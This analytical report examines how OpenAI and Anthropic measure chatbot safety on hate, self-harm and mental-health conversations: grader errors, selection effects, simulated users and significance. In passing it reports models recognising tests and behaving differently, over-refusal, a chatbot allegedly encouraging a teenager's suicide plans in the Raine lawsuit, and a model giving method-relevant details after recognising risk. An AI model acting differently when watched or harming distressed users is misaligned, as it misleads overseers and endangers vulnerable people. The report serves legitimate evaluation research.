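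true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (0.0685 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.05. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect diagnostic test.

The correction needs accurate error rates, which are expensive to obtain. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable answers, a developer who believed the figure was 2% would get a corrected estimate of 6.2%, and one who believed it was 4% would get 3.8%. People would have to check about 1,100 acceptable answers to measure a 3% false-alarm rate to within 1 percentage point. OpenAI did not publish its graders' catch rate or false-alarm rate with the GPT-5.5 Instant scores, so outsiders cannot make the correction.

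Hard prompts draw out more unsafe answers, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the answers flagged. With the same grader, that share would be about 88% if 0.5% of all answers were unsafe, but about 18% if 15% were.

A grader with the same error rates on two models still ranks them correctly, but it understates the gap between them. For example, if the grader catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, true unsafe rates of 5% and 10% would be measured as 6.85% and 10.7%.

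The models' ranking can reverse if the new model writes in a style that the grader judges less accurately. Suppose the new model's true unsafe rate is 6%, and the grader catches only 60% of its unsafe answers because they are long, polite and harmful in only one paragraph. Its measured rate would be 6.4%, compared with 6.85% for the old model, so the new model would look slightly safer. OpenAI's move from outright refusals to safe completions changed the style of answers in roughly this way, since a partly helpful answer is harder to grade than a one-line refusal.

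Recent evidence suggests that errors of this size are common. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic graders with human judgments of 236 answers from language models. Trained safety classifiers and language models with general instructions matched the human judgments on 69% to 87% of the answers. Agreement was highest, at 95.3% (11 disagreements), when the language model was given a separate checklist for each prompt. The checklist named the specific harms an answer could cause and listed acceptable behavior that should not count against it.

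The researchers work mainly at Tencent, and the company's model both wrote the checklists and was the best grader. But the checklists also improved agreement when two other models did the grading, so it is less likely that the gain came from a model grading with its own checklists. With 236 answers, the margin of error on the top result is about 3 points.

Even 95% agreement does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the unsafe rate. The grader in the worked example labels more than 96% of answers correctly, yet its estimate of the unsafe rate is more than a third too high. The error in the estimate depends on how the grader's mistakes divide between missed failures and false alarms, which a single agreement figure does not show.

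The choice of grader can also matter more than the choice of model. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier 2026 study found that switching classifiers changed the measured attack success rate by nearly 30 percentage points. They also cite 2025 work in which changes in style alone changed the judgments of language models used as graders.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. In 2025, OpenAI had people check the verdicts of its GPT-5 grader on a different test, which measured factual accuracy, and found 75% agreement. When staff looked at the disagreements, they concluded that the grader had tended to correctly identify more of the factual errors than the people had. Judgments about hate speech are probably harder to settle this way, because reviewers can disagree about the policy as well as the facts.

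### GPT-6 Astra and the trade-off with helpfulness

OpenAI renamed its metric from not_unsafe to safe completion rate with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The new metric covers what the model does as well as what it writes, which matters for models that can use other software. It still counts a refusal as safe.

OpenAI reported that Astra performed as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all its safety evaluations. In the August table, Sol had scored 0.982 on hate, 0.934 on self-harm and 0.765 on gore. In the commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that gore was the only category of the hard test that Astra had not saturated. By that judgment, the test was becoming saturated about a year after OpenAI introduced it to replace the Standard evaluation, which had the same problem.

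The phrase "as well as" again covers changes too small to confirm. In a separate test that combines text and images, Astra scored lower than Sol on hate, but OpenAI described the drop as not statistically significant. GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored high on that test, at 0.979 for hate and 0.982 for self-harm, so the test has the same difficulty with rare failures.

OpenAI's plot of safety against helpfulness shows whether a model became safer simply by refusing more. A new model that is better on one axis and no worse on the other is a Pareto improvement, so the developer does not have to trade helpfulness for safety. OpenAI found that Astra was a Pareto improvement over both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. Astra refused fewer harmless requests and was also less likely to add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would not measure.

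GPT-6 Sol's result was less clear. In OpenAI's biology tests, it gave safe answers to 98.0% of dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and dangerous uses), up from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of benign requests it answered without over-refusing fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error matters, which a significance test can't determine. An unnecessary refusal may turn away a historian asking about hate speech or a frightened person asking about self-harm, so each of those topics would need its own weighting.

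Astra's card also includes tests that OpenAI ran with some of the product's protections switched on. In the tests for users under 18, which used age-specific protections, Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including self-harm, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Mowshowitz was wary of very high scores on eating disorders, because the behavior that earns them may not always be good for the user. A grader can only check answers against the policy it is given, so if the policy is too cautious, overcautious answers will score highly.

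### Regression checks and release decisions

Each new model answers the same conversations as earlier models, so the Production Benchmarks work best as a regression check, showing whether an update has made something worse. GPT-5's scores fell significantly for threatening hate and sexual exploitation content. OpenAI researchers read the sexual exploitation answers and found that they broke the policy but were of low severity. The pass-or-fail score doesn't reflect severity, because it counts a mildly inappropriate answer the same as a dangerous one. On threatening hate, OpenAI noted that another of its models, o4-mini, performed similarly, with a score of 0.724, and promised to work on the problem.

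A significant fall in a score does not automatically stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant despite such falls for gore and sexual content. The company pointed to an additional safeguard intended to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, and to further restrictions on sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18. This is a reasonable way to use a test of the model alone, because the test can reveal a weakness and the company can then decide whether another part of the product makes up for it. But the published scores do not measure how well those other protections work.

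For self-harm, OpenAI also reviewed the model's answers during online experiments, in which some users receive a new version before everyone else, and saw no increase in undesirable answers. The company said it would continue monitoring after launch and investigate the differences between its offline tests and online results.

OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, a web page where the company publishes safety scores for its models, describes these tests as "one part of our decision making about model safety and deployment." Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than absolute scores because the same prompts, grader and policy apply to both models. An absolute threshold, such as requiring every model to score 0.95 on hate, would be much harder to defend, since GPT-5.5 Instant would have failed it in May and passed it in August.

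OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, and the release is another example of a measured regression leading to a change. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI saw that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz described as a partial remedy.

The card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness, or recognizing a test, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate its safety in use. Conversations based on real use should be harder to recognize as tests than artificial ones, but a model may still recognize them. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the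 original traffic.

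## OpenAI's October 2025 update for conversations about distress

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its Production Benchmarks included self-harm, but it was still developing reliable tests for emotional dependence and other kinds of mental distress. Such distress seemed to be rare among its users and was hard to measure. Less than three weeks after the release, a lawsuit drew attention to ChatGPT's conversations with one suicidal teenager.

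### The Raine lawsuit

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a legal group on the family's side, wrote that the family alleged Adam began using ChatGPT for homework, and that over several months the chatbot validated and encouraged his suicidal plans and helped him with them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family also alleged that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to human reviewers, and chose not to. The suit claims wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

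OpenAI disputes these allegations, which have not been proven in court. In its answer to the complaint, it attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

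Both descriptions of the chats can be true. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give a harmful answer elsewhere in the conversation, so a dangerous conversation could score high on a test that counted only referrals.

The litigation has since grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had coordinated similar cases into one proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October 2026, accusing the company of various illegal activities.

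On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. The company also said its classifiers had sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and failed to block content they should have blocked.

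### Why single-message tests missed the problem

A language model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far. A single-message test therefore measures the model at the start of a conversation, where OpenAI's safeguards work best. After several hundred messages, the same request follows a long history that includes the model's own replies. Adding more single-message prompts does not reproduce that history.

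A long conversation also gives the model more chances to fail. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 200 is about 63%, even if the safeguards never weaken.

The Raines' lawyers used OpenAI's own scores to argue that its testing was inadequate. As PPC Land reported, the complaint cited a score of 100% for GPT-4o on self-harm in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in multi-turn tests. (PPC Land calls these rates of identifying self-harm content, but OpenAI's metric is the share of acceptable answers.)

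The gap shows that a perfect score on the easier test gave false reassurance. It is unclear how much of the decline came from conversation length, because OpenAI also made the multi-turn test harder by choosing cases that its existing models had handled badly. GPT-4o was one of the models in use at the time. To isolate the effect of length, a developer could give the same model the same request after one, ten and a hundred earlier messages.

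### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, on October 3 and published the results on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The work covered self-harm and suicide, severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks.

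OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal answers, analyzing the model's answers, rating answers from different models, or giving general advice. This was a large change from GPT-4's red teaming in 2023, when OpenAI did not list suicide prevention or crisis counseling among its experts' fields.

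OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad answers look like. The one on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment to the model that harms a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside mental health experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions and policies.

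In one published example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies warmly that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations easier. In another, a frightened user believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into their mind. The model acknowledges the fear, tells the user plainly that no outside force can do this, and suggests calming exercises and people to contact. The answer is long for someone in a panic, and clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether a shorter one would be better.

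OpenAI used the guides both to train the model and to track its performance, so a mistake in the guides could affect the training without lowering the score. The written rules it used for GPT-4 had the same problem. Ratings by clinicians provide a partial check, although clinicians also helped shape the standards.

### How far the clinicians agreed

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in conversations about serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable or undesirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called fair reliability.

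Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each clinician judged half of the answers undesirable, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and an observed agreement of 74% would give a kappa of 0.48. If each judged 20% undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.19. OpenAI did not publish this share, so readers cannot tell which kappa is closer to the actual value.

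Disagreement also makes improvements look smaller. Suppose every answer has a correct verdict, and each clinician independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two clinicians disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the probability of disagreement is 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 26% corresponds to an e of about 15%. If the true share of undesirable answers fell from 20% to 10%, clinicians with this error rate would report a fall from 29% to 22%. The measured improvement would be 24% instead of the true 50%.

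### The reported fall of 65% to 80%

OpenAI estimated from real use of ChatGPT that the updated model's answers fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often than before. The company also used an automatic grader on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and had clinicians compare the new model with GPT-4o.

| Area | Fall in inadequate answers in real use, compared with August GPT-5 | Inadequate answers on the hard automated test, August to October | Fall reported by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
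|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 73% to 8%, a fall of 89% | 39% (677 answers) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% to 9%, a fall of 61% | 52% (630 answers) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 3%, a fall of 94% | 42% (507 answers) |

The clinicians' results support the claim that the answers improved, but they don't confirm the 65% to 80% figure because they measure the change from a different starting point, GPT-4o. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer inadequate answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update removed 65% of the rest, the total fall from GPT-4o would be about 74%, but the clinicians found a fall of 39%. Disagreement among the clinicians could explain part of the gap, as could the difference between hard test conversations and ordinary use.

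Estimates from real use are difficult partly because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many relevant conversations. The estimated fall for self-harm also covers a period when OpenAI introduced other safeguards, so the new model may not account for all of it.

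### The August and October scores

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the two versions of the model on 13 Production Benchmarks. The mental health and emotional reliance tests were new, and OpenAI ran the August version on them retrospectively. The mental health test covers conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The table shows the scores most relevant to distress and hate, with two others for comparison.

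| Category | August version | October version | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | +65.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | +46.9 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | +8.5 |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | +5.9 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 | +5.3 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.780 | 0.791 | +1.1 |
| Sexual/exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 | +12.5 |
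| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.8 |

Chance cannot explain the rise in the mental health score. With more than 1,000 conversations, each score has a margin of error of less than 3 points.

Something other than the work on distress may have contributed to the higher self-harm scores. Scores rose in 12 of the 13 categories, including several that had little to do with the update, and the rise for sexual exploitation was larger than either self-harm gain.

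In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported new scores for the same August and October versions, which give more reason for caution. Both versions scored 0.893 on self-harm/intent, so the earlier 5.9-point improvement had disappeared. The October version still scored higher on self-harm/instructions (0.943, up from 0.858) and mental health (0.944, up from 0.251).

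### The selection effect

Repeating a test does not correct for how the developer chose the prompts. If many of the hard cases in these tests were prompts that the August version had failed, the tests would favor any later model.

Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 10% of prompts, and a developer tests both on the prompts the first model failed. If the first model gives the same answers again, it scores 0%. The second fails only about 10% of these prompts, so it scores about 90%.

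A less extreme version can produce scores very close to the ones for mental health. Let s be the share of the test that comes from the old model's failures, and f the rate at which both models fail on prompts chosen without regard to the old model's answers. The expected scores are:

old model = (1 − s)(1 − f)

new model = 1 − f

If f is 7.4% and s is about 70%, the old model scores 27.3% and the new one 92.6%, so selection alone could in principle produce the whole gap.

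It probably did not, because the calculation assumes that the two models' failures are unrelated. Models from one company share much of their training and tend to fail on the same prompts. The November results also include gpt-5-thinking, a slower reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside the August model and did not target in the October update. If the mental health test were hard only for the August version, gpt-5-thinking should have scored about as well as the October version. It scored 0.466, compared with 0.251 for August and 0.944 for October.

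This suggests that much of the mental health gain was real. The comparison is imperfect, because gpt-5-thinking may have been weak in this area and the test may have included some of its failures. For emotional reliance, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.812, between August's 0.688 and October's 0.986, so selection could account for a larger part of that improvement. Selection matters less for self-harm/intent, where the November scores show no improvement.

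OpenAI could settle the question by running the test in reverse, collecting prompts that the October version failed on and giving them to the August version. The August version would do well on these prompts if the two models were equally good, but would probably fail many of them if the October version had really improved. OpenAI could also sample conversations about distress without looking at either model's answers, have both models respond, and ask clinicians to grade the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

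Measuring real use also avoids this kind of selection, since nobody chooses the conversations because a particular model failed. Mental health failures in real use fell by an estimated 65%, which is good evidence of improvement. The fall on the hard test was larger, at roughly 90%. We would expect this difference if the model improved and the test exaggerated how much, though the two measurements differ in other ways.

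Data from real use can't replace the hard tests before a release. OpenAI tried GPT-5.1 Instant on a limited number of users and found that its mental health answers were slightly better than the October version's, while its score on the hard test fell from 0.944 to 0.883. The company had low statistical confidence in the improvement because bad answers were rare. If one message in 100,000 received a bad answer, a developer would need about 4.7 million messages for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved.

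### Conversations with simulated users

OpenAI's hard tests had another weakness. In November, the company explained that they typically consisted of very long conversations in which earlier models had already behaved badly. The new model had to write the next reply. This shows whether a model can recover from earlier bad behavior, but not whether it would have behaved badly itself.

For the October update, OpenAI also tested its models on a separate set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable on them, but did not say whether that figure referred to replies or to whole conversations.

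In February 2026, OpenAI announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and its May card for GPT-5.5 Instant includes scores from such tests. A simulated user, which OpenAI describes as realistic but adversarial, talks to the model. The conversation changes depending on what the model writes, so a poor response to the first signs of distress can affect later turns.

OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final reply, whereas the dynamic tests grade every message from the model and report the share that follow the policy. Grading every message catches a harmful answer in the middle of a conversation that ends well, but readers can easily mistake the score for the share of conversations that were safe.

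GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.913 on self-harm in May, meaning 8.7% of its replies broke the policy. If each conversation had 20 replies, about 84% of conversations would contain at least one failure if failures were independent, but only 8.7% would if the failures all came from conversations that went wrong in every reply. The share of conversations with a failure would be more useful for judging the danger to a user, but OpenAI did not publish it.

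The length of the conversation also affects the score. One harmful reply gives a score of 90% in a conversation with 10 replies and 98% in one with 50, although the user receives the same harmful answer.

The following table gives the self-harm scores from the May card and from OpenAI's August update.

| Model | Measured in May 2026 | Measured in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.842 | Not reported |
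| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.976 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | Not reported | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | Not reported | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not reported | 0.911 |

As with the hate scores, the same models scored differently in May and August. GPT-5.3 Instant was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Instant in May and slightly behind it in August. A dynamic test has an extra source of variation, because a change in the simulated user can change the whole conversation. The scores also depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a person in distress, and OpenAI published no comparison with real users alongside them.

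Dynamic tests also make it harder to compare models. A paired statistical test such as McNemar's requires both models to answer the same prompts, but in a dynamic test the conversations diverge after the first reply. A developer can still pair results by scenario, but not by message.

Even with these problems, the dynamic test detected a decline that the static test missed. Between the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, the static self-harm score barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.934. The dynamic score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, which means the share of messages that broke the policy in that test tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this decline statistically significant.

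OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway. The company had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm during online experiments, and said it would investigate the difference. Such answers are rare in real use, so finding no increase in an experiment is weak evidence that there was none.

The dynamic mental health test has been less informative because it was saturated by May, when GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both scored 1.000 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.999.

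### Risk spread across conversations

Someone may mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation and ask a related question in another several days later. The second conversation can look harmless if the model has no access to the first. A test made of separate conversations cannot detect this problem, even if each conversation is long and realistic.

OpenAI described its response in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published in May 2026. A specially trained model writes what OpenAI calls safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them later if they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. Mental health professionals advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include, and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

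OpenAI tested these changes on conversations that imitate high-risk situations. When all the warning signs came within one long conversation, OpenAI's measure of safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the signs were spread across several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively.

OpenAI did not give the rates of safe responses before and after the update, but the reported 50% improvement limits how high the earlier rate could have been. If the improvement was relative, the earlier rate was at most 67%, because 1.5 times that rate cannot exceed 100%. If it was 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. On either reading, the model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these difficult cases before the update.

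The summaries can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that many summaries had small errors. If the scale starts at 1, it could also mean that about one in six got the lowest score and the rest were perfect. The difference matters because a serious error, such as a false note about suicidal intent, could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a crisis. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between answers with and without summaries. This is reassuring about typical use, but an average over everyday chats would reveal little about the few people with inaccurate notes.

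### GPT-6 Astra and implicit intent

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations with implicit intent, in which the danger typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. The tests cover violence as well as self-harm. To pass, the model has to combine ambiguous signs, recognize the danger and de-escalate. OpenAI also ran these prompts with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations.

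Testing with and without the safeguard can show how much protection comes from the model and how much from the information the product supplies. OpenAI reported significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on all of these sets and gave the scores in a chart.

Over-refusal is a particular concern in ambiguous conversations because a model could score well by treating every sad remark followed by a practical question as a sign of danger. OpenAI separately found that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, which makes this less likely, but that result covers sensitive requests in general. A closer test would pair each risky conversation with an innocent one that contains many of the same signs, such as a grieving person asking about a relative's medication, and count how often the model responds appropriately to both.

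## Anthropic's suicide and self-harm tests: scores and transcript review

Anthropic tests its models for harmful answers and over-refusals on suicide and self-harm. Policy experts also read the transcripts and describe how each model differs from earlier ones. In Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, 2026, the results varied widely with the kind of test. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 gave harmless answers to 98.80% of risky single messages, but behaved appropriately throughout only 63% of simulated conversations. With the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat site, the conversation score rose to 90%.

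### From single messages to whole conversations

In single-message tests, Sonnet 5 gave a potentially harmful answer about 1.2% of the time. It refused 0.15% of benign questions about suicide and self-harm. The margin of error on the rate of harmless answers (±0.30 percentage points) implies roughly 5,000 graded answers.

In the multi-turn test, policy experts write the persona, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the simulated user's messages. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 this way to test both Sonnet 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, which removes one source of variation between the two cards. The grader's rubric is specific to suicide and self-harm, so a score of 63% here isn't comparable with a score on another subject, such as violent extremism.

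A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately from start to finish. This is stricter than OpenAI's dynamic tests, which report the share of acceptable replies. The rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the 98.80% score on single messages and the 63% score on conversations. If each reply had an independent 1.2% chance of failing, as in the single-message test, a conversation would need about 38 replies before its chance of passing fell to 63%.

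The rubric probably explains some of the rest of the gap. Anthropic's multi-turn criteria also cover over-refusing and over-sharing, so a conversation can fail without containing dangerous information. The gap also predates Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of clearly risky single messages but in only 56% of multi-turn scenarios. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 98.6% and 86%.

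### Resuming real conversations midway

Anthropic also ran a stress test on real conversations that users had shared anonymously through the site's feedback button. In them, people had told an older Claude model about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles. The new model received each conversation so far and had to continue it. Changing direction is harder in this setup because the new model treats the older model's replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them.

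Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. These rates measure how well a model recovers after a conversation has gone wrong, so, as Anthropic notes, they can't be used to tell how often a conversation would go wrong. OpenAI's hard tests have the same limitation because they were built from long conversations that earlier models had mishandled.

The choice of conversations may also exaggerate the improvement since Opus 4.1. Anthropic said it specifically filtered the self-harm conversations for inappropriate responses, unlike those in a similar stress test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If some of those responses came from Opus 4.1, the test was especially hard for that model. This is less likely to distort the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, since both were newer than the models in the transcripts.

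The stress test's main advantage is that the user's messages come from real people. A simulated user may express distress more clearly than a real person would, or respond more predictably to advice.

### How many conversations, and what they can detect

Anthropic gives a margin of error of ±10 points for Sonnet 5's 63%. Rearranging the usual margin formula gives an estimate of the number of conversations:

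n ≈ p(1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)² = 0.63 × 0.37 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 90

Since Anthropic rounds the margin to a whole number, anything from about 81 to 99 would fit.

Other models' scores suggest slightly more conversations. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have margins of ±14 points, which implies about 48 conversations. Across five of Anthropic's 2026 cards, every self-harm score whose margin implies about 50 conversations is an even percentage (54%, 58%, 70% and so on). A test of exactly 50 conversations would produce only even percentages, because each conversation is worth 2 points.

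Anthropic tests the Fable and Mythos models only with "thinking", in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. For Sonnet 5 it combines results with and without thinking, so the total is probably two runs of 50. (A total of 100 is just above the range from the simple formula, but it fits the slightly wider margins that statisticians use for small samples.)

The table shows how large a gap between two scores must be to reach the usual 5% significance level, based on these estimates of 100 and 50 conversations.

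| Comparison | Scores | Gap, in points | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, no system prompt | 63% and 74% | 11 | 13 |
| Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, claude.ai | 90% and 82% | 8 | 10 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, no system prompt | 58% and 70% | 12 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5 with and without the system prompt | 90% and 63% | 27 | 11 |
| Fable 5 with and without the system prompt | 96% and 58% | 38 | 15 |

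The test results are enough to confirm the effect of the system prompt, but not any of these differences between models. Anthropic correctly described Sonnet 5's drop from its predecessor's 74% as not statistically significant. But a true drop of that size would be serious, because it would mean 11 more failed conversations in every 100. Anthropic would need about 275 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

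These calculations treat every conversation as independent. If Anthropic ran the same 50 scenarios with and without thinking, the 100 results contain less information than 100 unrelated ones would. But comparing the two models' results scenario by scenario could reveal smaller differences.

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 gives a rough check on the noise in the scores, because they share the same underlying model and differ in the safeguards around it. Without a system prompt, they scored 58% and 54%, a difference of two conversations out of 50.

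Anthropic has been less careful with some other comparisons. Its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described their scores as a regression from Mythos Preview's 70%, but the gaps of 12 and 16 points could both be due to chance.

Anthropic could clearly run a larger test. The Sonnet 5 card reports a multi-turn child safety score of 88% ±3 points, which implies several hundred conversations. The single-turn self-harm test is larger still, and Anthropic could use it to confirm that Sonnet 5's harmless rate was 0.85 points below Sonnet 4.6's 99.65%. So Anthropic can measure small changes on a test its models almost never fail, but can't confirm an 11-point change on one they often fail.

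### The effect of the system prompt

The system prompt raised some models' scores far more than others'. In the Sonnet 5 card, the prompt added 38 points to the multi-turn score for Fable 5, 27 for Sonnet 5 and 24 for Claude Opus 4.8, but only 8 for Sonnet 4.6. Adding the prompt therefore moved Sonnet 4.6 from the highest score to the lowest.

Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 do not differ significantly with or without the system prompt, but their gains from the prompt do (p ≈ 0.02, assuming 100 independent conversations per score). Ranking the models without the prompt is therefore a poor guide to their behavior on claude.ai. Anthropic also revises the prompt between releases, so a claude.ai score measures the combined effect of the model and the prompt.

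The score without a system prompt still matters for people who use Claude through other companies' products. Those companies connect to the model through its API, the interface that lets their software send it messages, and write their own system prompts. Anthropic encourages them to include instructions similar to claude.ai's wherever users might be in distress. A tutoring or companion app without those instructions may behave more like the version that scored 63%.

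Anthropic writes some of these instructions in response to failures in its own tests. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic told the model to keep its answers concise where appropriate, not to speculate about a user's mental state, and not to present itself as always available. If the company then tests the model on the same scenarios, scores may rise partly because the instructions fit those scenarios unusually well. Testing on new scenarios, written by people who had not seen the prompt, would show how much of the improvement carries over to other conversations.

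With the prompt, Sonnet 5 refused 0.45% of benign single-message questions about suicide and self-harm, three times the rate without it. This small increase in over-refusals seems reasonable given the 27-point improvement on the multi-turn test.

These scores don't account for the other protections on claude.ai. A classifier there scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and can trigger a banner that directs the user to a helpline or a trained person to chat with. The banner draws on a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The banner could help someone the model has answered badly, but it doesn't remove the bad answer.

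### What the experts found in the transcripts

Anthropic's policy experts judged Sonnet 5's handling of suicide and self-harm comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6's, but they found that it was better in some ways and worse in others. These differences would not have been visible in a single score.

Sonnet 5 offered crisis resources sooner and was less likely to present itself as an alternative to a crisis line or to promise the user that it would always be there. Such promises could give someone a reason to put off contacting a person who can help.

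The experts also found a weakness in how Sonnet 5 handled signs of distress from earlier in a conversation. In part of the test, the simulated user mentions something like losing a job, and later asks a question that could draw out information relevant to a suicide method, without mentioning the distress again. Sonnet 5 identified the risk about as often as Sonnet 4.6, but acted on it less consistently and more often gave relevant details in a later reply.

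A pass-or-fail grade does not distinguish this failure from missing the warning, although the remedies differ. A reminder of earlier danger signs, like the safety summaries OpenAI introduced in May, might help a model that had missed or forgotten them, but it would do less for one that recognizes the danger and answers anyway. The claude.ai system prompt reduced the problem, but Anthropic still lists it as something to improve in the model itself.

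Sonnet 5 also more often suggested a diagnosis, usually depression, to users who had not mentioned one. Anthropic had seen this in Mythos 5 and reduced it in Fable 5 by changing the system prompt, but the same approach worked less well on Sonnet 5.

The experts look for some of the same behaviors in each release, so their findings can show a pattern over time. The table compares each model with the earlier one named in the column heading. A dash means Anthropic did not mention a change in its summary of suicide and self-harm conversations.

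| Behavior | Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview | Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests physical substitutes for self-harm | More often | More often, and a wider range | More often | Less often |
| Suggests a diagnosis the user had not disclosed | – | More often | More often | – |
| Presents itself as always available | More often | – | Less often | – |
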